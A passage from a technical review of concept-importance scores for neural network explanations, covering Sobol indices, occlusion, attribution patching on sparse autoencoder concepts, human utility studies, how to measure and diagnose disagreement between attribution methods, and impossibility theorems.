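The choice of importance score can directly affect one of FACE's measures. FACE measures the simplicity of an explanation by the Gini index of its importance scores, which is 0 when all the scores are equal and rises as a few concepts dominate. At a linear head, Sobol indices are proportional to squared contributions, and squaring exaggerates the differences. Contributions of 3, 2 and 1 have a Gini index of 0.22, while the corresponding Sobol indices have a Gini index of 0.38. The Gini index can compare dictionaries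 scored in the same way, but a paper that uses occlusion would seem to have more complex explanations than one that uses Sobol indices, even with identical concepts.

COCKATIEL applied the same combination of NMF and Sobol indices to text. Jourdan and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa, a language model they fine-tuned to classify reviews, and on LSTMs they trained from scratch. They factorised the last layer's activations for whole texts or single sentences, using separate dictionaries for positive and negative reviews. They report that the explanations did well on fidelity metrics, which is evidence for the combination as a whole.

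They support the Sobol score with sensitivity analysis, where total indices are a standard tool, and with work showing that the Jansen estimator computes these indices well. But an accurate estimate of the index doesn't make it the right measure. If a positive review includes a complaint about the film's ending, a concept for such complaints could get a high Sobol index even though it lowers the "positive" logit. The clearest comparison of scores on text is still the film-review experiment in *Look at the Variance!*, which scored words instead of concepts. In that experiment, occlusion did better on BERT than Sobol indices with their usual masks.

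### Evidence from people

The largest human study in this group tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. Fel and colleagues recruited online participants for CRAFT and followed a design by Colin and colleagues. Each participant saw five images with the network's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the network's output for seven new images without explanations. Each participant did this three times, with different images each time. The *utility* of an explanation is the participants' average accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had trained without explanations. A value of 1 means the explanation didn't help.

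The study had three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves but had a bias that participants had to discover. The second used leaves that only experts can tell apart, and the third used a network's mistakes on two species of fox. The table also includes heatmaps of pixel importance from the benchmark by Colin and colleagues.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
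|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Heatmap, plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Heatmap, gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap, Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Heatmap, SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Heatmap, occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, class concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with concept heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

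CRAFT did very well on huskies and wolves, slightly better than the heatmaps on leaves, and worse than no explanation on foxes. The fairest comparison between concept methods is ACE against CRAFT without its heatmaps, since neither shows where a concept is in the image. On huskies and wolves, participants averaged 71 per cent with ACE and 85 per cent with CRAFT. But ACE finds concepts by clustering image segments and ranks them by TCAV, while CRAFT finds them by factorising crops and ranks them by Sobol index. The gain could come entirely from clearer concepts, so it doesn't establish which importance score is better.

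In the heatmap rows, the score varies while the form of the explanation stays the same, but the scores are for pixels instead of concepts. No score was best on every task. Occlusion was the most useful of the five on huskies and wolves and the least useful on foxes, where the plain gradient was the most useful. Several of these gaps are no larger than the control group's distance from 1, so the order within a task is uncertain. The choice of score may matter less to people with concepts, where it changes only the order and the numbers, than with pixels, where it changes the whole heatmap.

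Other human tests in these papers evaluated the concepts themselves and did not ask people to use an importance score. For CRAFT, 73 people looked for the odd one out among five image crops. Those without machine-learning expertise found it 61 per cent of the time for concepts and 67 per cent for sub-concepts from an earlier layer. For FaCT, 38 volunteers rated how easy concepts were to interpret. Jourdan and colleagues checked whether their concepts matched the ones people would use to judge a review.

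A study isolating the effect of the importance score would give every participant the same images and concepts, and vary only which concepts the explanation lists first. It would need larger groups than CRAFT's, which had 22 to 32 people. If each person makes 21 predictions with an accuracy of about 85 per cent, the difference between two groups of 26 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points from chance alone. A study with groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, and differences in ability between participants would raise that threshold. The study would also need concepts that the scores rank differently, since two scores that agree on the top three concepts would produce the same explanation.

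## Scoring thousands of concepts in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary holds thousands of concepts, compared with a few dozen in a typical factorised dictionary. Only a few of them are active on any one input, meaning that their coefficients are above zero. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods for language models, trained an autoencoder with 16,384 concepts on activations of 4,096 numbers each. With a dictionary that large, the computation needed for a score depends mainly on whether the analyst can skip the inactive concepts.

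Suppose 64 of the 16,384 concepts are active. Removing an inactive concept changes its coefficient from zero to zero, which has no effect on the output, so the analyst only needs to test the other 64:

| Score | Head evaluations, all concepts | Head evaluations, active concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 16,385 | 65 |
| Total Sobol, 32 rows of masks | 524,320 | 2,080 |
| Gradient × input | 1, plus a backward pass | 1, plus a backward pass |

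Removing each active concept and each pair of active concepts in turn would take 2,081 evaluations, about as many as the Sobol indices need. Unlike those indices, the pairwise removals can show which concepts are redundant.

The shortcut works only with a zero baseline. With a mean baseline, removing an inactive concept raises its coefficient from zero to the average, so all 16,384 concepts need testing. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends a zero baseline for autoencoder concepts because they are non-zero only when they make an activation differ from its mean. This argument is reasonable if the autoencoder stores the mean in a constant term, but it doesn't hold for a concept that is active on every input, like those in FaCT that seemed to represent the average activation.

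### Concepts that are absent

An inactive concept has a coefficient of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by a mask, so its Sobol index is always zero. This score is right for finding which of the concepts present affected the output, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding an absent concept.

Sometimes a model produces an output because a concept is absent. A language model may continue "The teacher" with "is" instead of "are" partly because its concept for plural nouns is inactive. A multiplicative mask on that sentence cannot show this, because the inactive concept's activation is zero and stays zero when multiplied.

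One solution is to set the inactive concept to a typical active value, such as its median over the inputs where it is active, and run the head again. This takes one evaluation per concept, or 16,320 for all the inactive ones. Multiplying each concept's derivative by its typical value gives a quick estimate of which ones to try. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) suggests using gradients similarly to find concepts that would have a large effect if activated. Another solution is to take the coefficient from a second input, such as "The teachers".

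### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with its value from another input, and it needs a separate run for every concept. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate activation for each token at each layer, so the number of runs grows quickly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used one autoencoder at each of the 26 layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 425,984 concepts in total. In each example, between about 10,700 and 31,100 of these concepts differed between the two inputs, so patching them one at a time would take that many runs.

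Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply it to autoencoder concepts in Pythia-70M, a small language model. For the teacher example, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The teacher" and on "The teachers", and store the concept coefficients from both runs.
2. Choose an output to explain, here the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".
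3. Run a backward pass on "The teacher" to get the derivative of this output with respect to every coefficient.
4. Multiply each derivative by the difference between the concept's two coefficients.

If cᵢ is the coefficient from the second input, the estimated change in output is

(cᵢ − uᵢ) · ∂y/∂uᵢ

Suppose the plural-noun concept has a coefficient of 0 in the first sentence and 3 in the second, and its derivative is 0.8. The estimate is (3 − 0) × 0.8 = 2.4, so copying this coefficient should move the output by 2.4 towards "are".

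When there is no second input, Marks and colleagues set cᵢ to zero. The formula then estimates the effect of removing the concept, which this literature usually calls ablation. The result is gradient times input with the sign reversed, because it measures the output after the change minus the output before.

### Where the linear estimate fails

Attribution patching assumes that the derivative is constant from uᵢ to cᵢ. Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways this assumption makes an important component look unimportant.

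The first is saturation, which often occurs in attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. Suppose an attention weight is a sigmoid function of a matching score, and a swap lowers the score from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at 6, so the linear estimate is a drop of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The correction applies to the queries and keys that determine the weights, so it doesn't directly cover an autoencoder concept that feeds into many attention heads.

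The second is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component might raise the output by 5 directly and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, it gives −5 instead of −4, and the total estimate is 0. To find such cases, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer.

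Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give an example from GPT-2 Small. In a standard test called indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. One attention head that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th.

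### What Integrated Gradients corrects

Marks and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to reduce the error from saturation, averaging the derivative over ten points between the two coefficients. Their printed formula adds the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which would make every estimate ten times too large but leave the ranking unchanged.

For speed, they process all the concepts in a layer in parallel, so the coefficients move together. This can introduce a new error when concepts interact. In the earlier product example, Integrated Gradients gave each concept 0.5, although removing either one lowers the output by 1. Moving one concept at a time avoids this error, and with enough points the result converges to the exact effect of the swap. But each concept then needs several backward passes, whereas a single forward pass would measure the effect directly.

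The method needs separate passes for each layer, even when it interpolates all of a layer's concepts together. *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), also tests a variant that interpolates the model's input instead, which covers all the layers at once. With five interpolation points, this variant takes about 5 passes instead of 160 for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

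### How closely the estimate matches ablation

Marks and colleagues plotted estimated effects against exact ones for autoencoder concepts on 30 inputs. The estimates were generally good, but attribution patching underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where Integrated Gradients was considerably more accurate. The paper gives no correlation, and Pythia-70M has only six layers, so the result is encouraging but early and imprecise.

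Kramár and colleagues studied larger models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but scored neurons and parts of attention heads. They measured how many runs each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Ranking by attribution patching took fewer runs than the other methods they tried, and their corrected version usually took even fewer. They tested only the ranking, so their results don't show whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

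The best figures for autoencoder concepts come from a more recent study by Zhang and Wang, which compared the estimates with exact patching on 50 IOI prompts, using dictionaries of 24,576 concepts at two layers of GPT-2 Small. About 2,500 concepts per layer had a measurable effect. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. The average absolute error was about 14 times larger at layer 9, where more concepts had large effects.

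These correlations are high, but they come from one task on one small model. A few concepts with large effects can also dominate a correlation, so even at 0.9996, the many concepts with small effects could be ranked in the wrong order.

The agreement is much worse for larger parts of a network. In the same model, the median error was about 5 per cent for attention heads but 42 per cent for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. One autoencoder concept is only a small part of that total, so swapping it changes the activation less and the linear estimate tends to be more accurate. A result for whole layers is therefore a poor guide to how well attribution patching works on concepts.

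Mueller and colleagues instead test which method best finds a circuit, the set of components and connections that performs a task. They set everything outside the circuit to its values from a second input and measure how far the output moves from the full model's. They repeat this for ten circuit sizes. A score of 0 is perfect, and random circuits score about 0.7. The table shows three of their tests, two on IOI and one on multiple-choice questions.

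| Method for scoring connections | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, moving the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients, moving each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

On Qwen-2.5, the estimates produced better circuits than the exact effects they approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching suffered because they had to run it on fewer examples. They also note that the effect of changing one connection may not predict what happens when many change together. Under either explanation, a good circuit score is not evidence that an estimate agrees with ablation. Integrated Gradients with the input variant did best on average, but here the benchmark scored connections and neurons, not autoencoder concepts.

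### Newer corrections to the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) replaces the gradients in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards and divides it among the units that contributed to it. The method still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On IOI, it raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large.

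A simple rule of this kind replaces a unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. Take the earlier "lemon" logit, 5 · min(u, 2), with u = 4. The slope is 0, but the ratio is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Multiplying the ratio by u gives 10, the correct effect of removing the concept. But for a swap that lowers u from 4 to 1, the rule gives a fall of 7.5, and the true fall is 5. The large improvement in GPT-2 Large is for whole feed-forward outputs, where the plain gradient had failed almost completely. The gain could be much smaller on autoencoder concepts, where the plain gradient may leave little error to correct.

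Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the derivative changes. For a concept whose coefficient changes by d, the corrected estimate is

d · ∂y/∂uᵢ + ½d² · ∂²y/∂uᵢ²

With d = 3, a first derivative of 2 and a second derivative of −1, the first estimate is 6 and the correction is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is 1.5. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate gives a reliability score, here 0.75. A score near or above 1 means the first estimate could be badly wrong.

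For the autoencoder concepts in GPT-2 Small, this correction removed 81 to 86 per cent of the average error. But it can overshoot when the change is large. On IOI with Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important attention heads from 22 to 47 per cent. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18 per cent.

Zhang and Wang recommend computing the reliability score for every component and correcting only the doubtful ones. But the score already includes the second-order term, so computing it for every component also computes every correction. The term takes two backward passes per component, whereas patching the component exactly takes one forward pass. For a single concept on a single input, running the ablation is therefore simpler and more accurate.

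### The autoencoder's error term

Marks and colleagues write an activation as the weighted sum of the concept directions, plus a constant and an error term:

a = uVᵀ + b + e

The error e is the autoencoder's version of the residual from earlier sections. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted Pythia-70M.

The usual solution is to compute the error vector e once for the original input and hold it fixed while changing the concepts, so that each ablation score measures the change from the model's real output. Marks and colleagues also give e its own importance score. A large score means the concepts leave out an important part of the explanation, but a single score for the whole vector doesn't show what information the autoencoder missed.

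The code has to treat e as a constant when computing the derivatives. If it recalculates e as a − uVᵀ − b inside the backward pass, any increase in a concept lowers e by the same amount, and every concept gets a gradient of zero. But blocking the gradient at e would also cut off concepts in earlier layers, so Marks and colleagues pass the full gradient through to them. For one layer, the analyst can avoid both problems by multiplying the gradient at the original activation by each concept direction.

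The error can be large. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 6 per cent at the first layer to 53 per cent at layer 22. Even a small unexplained share can be misleading, because a few extremely large activations may account for most of the variance. In one example from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the largest component. The paper's approximate formula implies that this component held about 99.9 per cent of the variance.

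The same paper shows that massive activations can also distort ablation. Removing a single concept from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by up to 17 per cent. Such a concept may rank first because it carries the massive activations rather than because it represents something meaningful in the text, so it is worth checking whether the top-ranked concept is active on almost every input before naming it.

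### One concept at many token positions

An autoencoder usually applies the same dictionary at every token, so one concept can have many coefficients in a single sentence. Suppose a sentence has 100 tokens with 64 active concepts at each. Removing each active coefficient separately takes 6,401 runs, and computing Sobol indices with 32 rows takes 204,832. If only 2,000 different concepts are active in the sentence, using one mask per concept across all its positions reduces the Sobol total to 64,032 runs.

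If all the sentences follow the same template, Marks and colleagues score each position separately and average over the sentences. This distinguishes a concept on the subject of a sentence from the same concept on a later noun. If the sentences don't share a template, they add up the scores over all positions in each sentence before averaging.

The summed effects of removing a concept at each position separately can differ from the effect of removing it everywhere at once. Suppose a concept has coefficients of 2 and 1.5 at two positions, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing it only at the first position lowers the output by 0.5, and only at the second has no effect, for a sum of 0.5. Removing it at both lowers the output by 2. Gradient times input also sums to 2 here, matching the joint removal. If the explanation is about the concept in the whole sentence, the analyst should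 remove it at every position at once.

### Screening by gradient, then confirming by ablation

Gradients are fast and ablation is exact, so analysts commonly combine them. Kramár and colleagues rank the components by the absolute value of the attribution-patching estimate, then measure their exact effects by patching them in that order. If 20,000 concepts have non-zero estimates and the analyst confirms only the top 200 by ablation, this takes about 203 passes instead of 20,000. Screening with gradients is unnecessary for the 64 active concepts at a single token, because ablating them all takes only 65 evaluations.

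Confirmation by ablation catches false positives, which have a large estimate but no real effect, but it misses important concepts whose gradient scores were too low to make the list. To check for these, the analyst can ablate a random sample of the rejected concepts. If none of 300 has a large effect, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the rejected concepts do. With 19,800 rejected concepts, almost 200 important ones could still be missed.

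Kramár and colleagues test several rejected components in each run by patching them in random groups. For each component, they compare the average effect of groups with and without it, and compute an upper limit on the effect it could have. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, so the limit is less reliable when components interact strongly.

After confirming concepts one at a time, the analyst should remove the selected ones together. Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier that had learned to predict a person's profession from their gender, because the two always matched in its training data. They selected concepts by estimated effect, and a person then picked out those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Removing these raised the accuracy of predicting profession on balanced data from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent and lowered the accuracy of predicting gender from 87.4 to 54.0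 per cent, close to chance. The result supports the whole procedure, including the human judgement, but doesn't show whether another score would have selected better concepts.

### Sobol indices at this scale

The group test of Kramár and colleagues uses random masks, but it compares average outputs, much as RISE does, and doesn't divide up the variance. No published work seems to use Sobol indices on the concepts of a language model's sparse autoencoder. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes their use in COCKATIEL, where the concepts come from matrix factorisation. The closest example in size is FaCT, which used only four rows of masks to compute them for large dictionaries in image classifiers.

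Screening the concepts first would make the number of evaluations manageable. For a shortlist of 20 concepts, the total indices take 672 evaluations with 32 rows of masks, or 2,688 with a more reliable 128 rows. All other concepts stay at full strength, so the indices describe only the shortlisted concepts and the interactions among them. A gradient screen can leave out redundant concepts, whose derivatives may all be zero, so it makes sense to add any active concepts whose directions are similar to those of concepts already on the list.

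## What to do when the scores disagree

Two scores disagree when they lead a reader to different conclusions about the same concepts. Readers can't tell this from the raw numbers, because a gradient, a drop in logits and a share of variance are in different units. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain model predictions, and 24 said that values from different methods are not directly comparable. Most of them look instead at the top few features, their order and their signs.

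### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, which work for concepts too:

- Top-n overlap (usually called top-k): the share of the top n concepts that both rankings include.
- Rank agreement: the share of the top n that both rankings put in the same position.
- Sign agreement: the share of the top n that both include with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement: the share of the top n with the same position and the same sign.
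- Rank correlation: Spearman's coefficient over a chosen set of concepts.
- Pairwise rank agreement: the share of pairs of concepts that both rankings put in the same order.

For k concepts without ties, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² ÷ (k(k² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between concept i's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The lemon photograph from the worked examples has contributions of 3, −2.5, 1 and 0, which give these rankings:

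| Concept | Occlusion score | Occlusion rank | Total Sobol index | Sobol rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peel texture | 3 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| Wooden table | −2.5 | 4 | 0.38 | 2 | 4 |
| Leaves | 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 3 | 1 |
| Cut wedge | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 60 = 0.4. The two rankings share one of their top two concepts and put four of the six pairs of concepts in the same order.

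These values mean little unless they are compared with the level expected by chance. Two random rankings of 25 concepts have an average top-five overlap of 0.2. With 7 concepts, the average is 0.71 and the overlap can't fall below 0.6.

Inactive concepts can also make two scores seem to agree. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 8,192 concepts, of which 64 are active and have positive scores, and two methods rank those 64 in unrelated orders. The other concepts all tie at zero, so the rank correlation over all 8,192 is above 0.999. The analyst should compute the correlation over the active concepts only.

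### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, KernelSHAP and LIME. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The study covers input features, such as a person's age or a word in a sentence, so its figures don't transfer directly to concepts.

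The researchers used four datasets. COMPAS has 7 features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit has 20 for each of 1,000 loan applicants. Of the other two, one contains news sentences and the other photographs. On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has more features to rank.

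On the COMPAS models, the gradient methods formed two groups. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but no method agreed with one in the other group. At a linear head, the first group measures a concept's weight and the second measures its contribution. Model complexity, which Krishna and colleagues suggest makes it harder for each method to find the true explanation, cannot explain this split, because the split also appeared with logistic regression, whose logit is linear.

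For the news sentences, the comparison covered the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but two random rankings would score only about 0.02. The plain gradient and gradient times input had an overlap of 0.61, compared with about 0.25 by chance.

On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels. Because the researchers used different methods at the two scales, this doesn't show that coarser features reduce disagreement. We therefore can't infer that scores for a small concept dictionary will agree just because it is more like a set of regions than a set of pixels.

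In the interviews, 21 of the 25 data scientists said they had often seen methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues then surveyed 25 people from universities and industry online, asking each to compare five pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. The participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. In about a third of cases, they gave a reason unrelated to the explanation itself, such as the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they picked the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition defeats the purpose of an explanation, because it leads people to reject surprising findings such as the ski pants behind the label "shovel".

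Later work often cites the study's figure that 86 per cent of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or offered no way to resolve disagreements. The figure seems to represent 12 of the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Of the 14, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but there is no sign of a standard procedure in it.

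### Finding the cause

Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for deciding whether two methods really disagree in their July 2026 survey. The analyst checks that both methods explain the same output and the same features, compares their baselines and how they remove features, and measures the sampling error of each. The analyst reports a real disagreement only if all of these match. For concept scores, the analyst also needs to check how each method summarizes scores over inputs and which sign convention it uses.

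The output is the first thing to compare, because changing it can change how the concepts rank. Suppose the lemon concepts contribute 3.5, −2.5, 0 and 0 to the "orange" logit. Their contributions to "lemon" minus "orange" are then −0.5, 0, 1 and 0, so peel texture drops from first place to last. Both scores must also use the same layer, the same dictionary and the same scaling of its directions, and start from the same activation, either the real one or its reconstruction.

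The next step is to recompute one score with the other's baseline. In the worked example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 gave occlusion scores of (1.5, 0, 0.75, −5). Ranked by absolute value, they correlate at −0.4 with the original scores, so changing the baseline can alter the occlusion ranking more than switching to Sobol does. Sobol indices can also use the new baseline if each mask moves its coefficient between the actual value and 1 instead of 0. They become (0.08, 0, 0.02, 0.90), the same order as the absolute occlusion scores. In the benchmark on flood images, changing only the replacement was enough to rank dry land above water.

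For global scores, the analyst should apply the same summary to both methods. TCAV counts positive signs, so it should be compared with the share of images that have a positive occlusion score, not with the mean occlusion score. Comparing the scores image by image also helps, because class means can hide disagreements. Suppose one method gives two concepts scores of (2, 1) in one image and (1, 2) in another, and a second method gives the reverse in each. The methods disagree on both images, but all the class means are 1.5.

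The sign convention explains the whole disagreement in the lemon example. The absolute occlusion scores are 3, 2.5, 1 and 0, which rank the concepts as the Sobol indices do, so the rank correlation rises from 0.4 to 1. Krishna and colleagues choose the top features by magnitude, so they would have found the same top two concepts with both scores. For a whole class, the analyst should take absolute values for each image before averaging. Attribution patching reverses the sign when it estimates removal, so a correct implementation can correlate at −1 with gradient times input.

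Sampling error is the last thing to rule out. The analyst repeats each score with a new random seed and correlates the two runs. If Sobol indices correlate at 0.8 between runs, they will correlate at only about √0.8 = 0.89 with another method's exact scores, even if the true rankings are identical. TCAV can vary much more between runs, especially for neutral concepts. Krishna and colleagues largely avoided sampling error by increasing the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing. On COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, so its Shapley values were exact.

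If the rankings still differ after all this, the scores measure different things about the network.

### What to report

Readers can make these checks themselves if the analyst has reported the settings. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies of input features. The right-hand column adapts it to concepts:

| Item | What to report for a concept score |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Network, layer, and the logit, probability or difference explained; one image or a class |
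| Features and display | How the dictionary was made, its size and scaling; signed or absolute scores |
| Baseline | Zero, mean or other value, and the data behind any mean |
| Meaning of removal | One concept at a time, or the range and distribution of the masks |
| Path or sampling design | Path and number of points, or number of rows and type of sequence |
| Mathematical properties | For example, whether the scores add up to the change in output |
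| Sampling error | Random seeds, repeats and confidence intervals |
| Sanity check | How the ranking changes when the head has random weights |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one test of each, with its own baseline |
| Known weaknesses | For example, saturation, redundant concepts or a missing sign |

A concept study should add two items to the checklist, the reconstruction error and the rule for summarising scores over a class. The main settings for the lemon photograph fit in one sentence: "We computed signed occlusion scores for the 'lemon' logit of one image at the penultimate layer, with four concepts and a baseline of zero."

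### What the impossibility results say

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer about a model from importance scores alone. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline (or its average output across baselines, if there are several). A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem doesn't apply to occlusion, the plain gradient or total Sobol indices, because they are not complete.

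A head with one concept shows the problem. Let the coefficient be u = 4 and the baseline 0, and compare two possible heads:

y = u/2 and y = min(u, 6 − u)

Both heads output 0 at the baseline and 2 at u = 4, so any complete method gives the concept a score of 2. But increasing the concept slightly from there raises the first head's output and lowers the second's. A positive score therefore doesn't show that increasing the concept would increase the output.

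The theorem generalises this example. For any two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling, there are models with each kind that get the same score. A test that uses only the score is then no better than a random guess, in the sense that its rate of correct detections cannot exceed its rate of false alarms in the worst case. This requires three conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously on both sides of its current value.
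- The baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions that behave one way near the input and another way further off.

A ReLU head with several layers can plausibly meet the last condition, but a linear head doesn't. The theorem also doesn't cover a concept with an NMF coefficient of zero, which is already at the baseline and can only increase. It doesn't cover complete removal either, because the range of changes would then include the baseline. The theorem is therefore a reason not to use Integrated Gradients to predict the effects of small changes in a concept, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless for estimating what a concept contributed.

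Bilodeau and colleagues also tested Integrated Gradients and SHAP on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Both methods were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image features were single pixels, which usually have very little effect, so the image results may not apply to concepts.

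They propose querying the model directly. In one of their examples, detecting a small effect among ten features with over 90 per cent reliability takes about 20,000 evaluations, because the guarantee has to hold for every model of a broad type. Varying one concept at a time takes far fewer. With 25 concepts and 20 values of each coefficient, the analyst can plot a curve for each concept from 500 head evaluations in total, though the curves won't show joint effects.

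Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat a feature attribution as a simple function meant to approximate the model near an input. According to Bilodeau and colleagues' summary, the paper shows that methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients always have some neighbourhood where the approximation doesn't match the model. The close-up lemon photograph, with a logit of 5 · min(u, 2) and u = 4, illustrates the general idea. A flat line fits the logit near u = 4, and a line with slope 2.5 gives the right total change from 0 to 4, but no single line fits the whole range. On this view, choosing a score partly means choosing the range over which it should be accurate.

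*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rank the features differently. The result matters when comparing explanations of retrained networks, but it doesn't explain why two scores disagree about one fixed network.

### Interpreting, averaging or testing

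One response to a real disagreement is to treat it as information. Sarpong and Commey limit this to methods that share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution, and attribute any other disagreement to those choices and not to the model. That rule is too strict. Occlusion and Sobol remove concepts in different ways, yet at a linear head with the same baseline, absolute occlusion scores and exact Sobol indices always give the same ranking. If the rankings differ at another head, that head cannot be linear over the range of the masks. The disagreement has revealed something about the network, and the pattern suggests what to check next:

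| Pattern | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Large gradient, occlusion score of zero | The concept is absent from the image | Look at its coefficient |
| Gradient of zero, large occlusion score | Saturation | Lower the coefficient in steps |
| Gradient and occlusion score with opposite signs | The output rises and then falls as the concept grows | Lower the coefficient in steps |
| Small occlusion score, large Sobol index | Another concept can replace this one | Remove similar concepts together |

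Another response is to average the scores. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) mentions AGREE, a method that weights each explanation by the explainer's confidence. Averaging works well for repeated estimates of the same quantity, such as Sobol indices from ten random seeds, but is much harder to justify for different scores. Their units differ, so the analyst has to average ranks or rescale the values. Similar methods also get extra weight. At a linear head, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank concepts by the same contributions, so a plain average would count that ranking four times and the Sobol ranking once.

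Averaging the ranks from different scores can hide their disagreement without resolving it, because the average may match just one of the scores. For the maximum head with leaves, y = max(u₁, u₂) + 0.5u₃, averaging the ranks from occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Sobol puts yellow colour first, leaves second and the dimpled surface third. This is the same order that Integrated Gradients gives alone, which had the worst C-Deletion result and the best C-Insertion result of the three.

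The remaining option is to choose a score by testing, provided the test doesn't favour one score by sharing its baseline or its way of removing concepts. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, then looking for a method that addresses it directly. If the question is whether the network would still answer "lemon" without the table, the analyst can remove the table and check, without having to choose between scores. When the question is too vague to suggest an experiment, reporting both rankings and explaining the difference is more honest than choosing one.

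### Claims about stability

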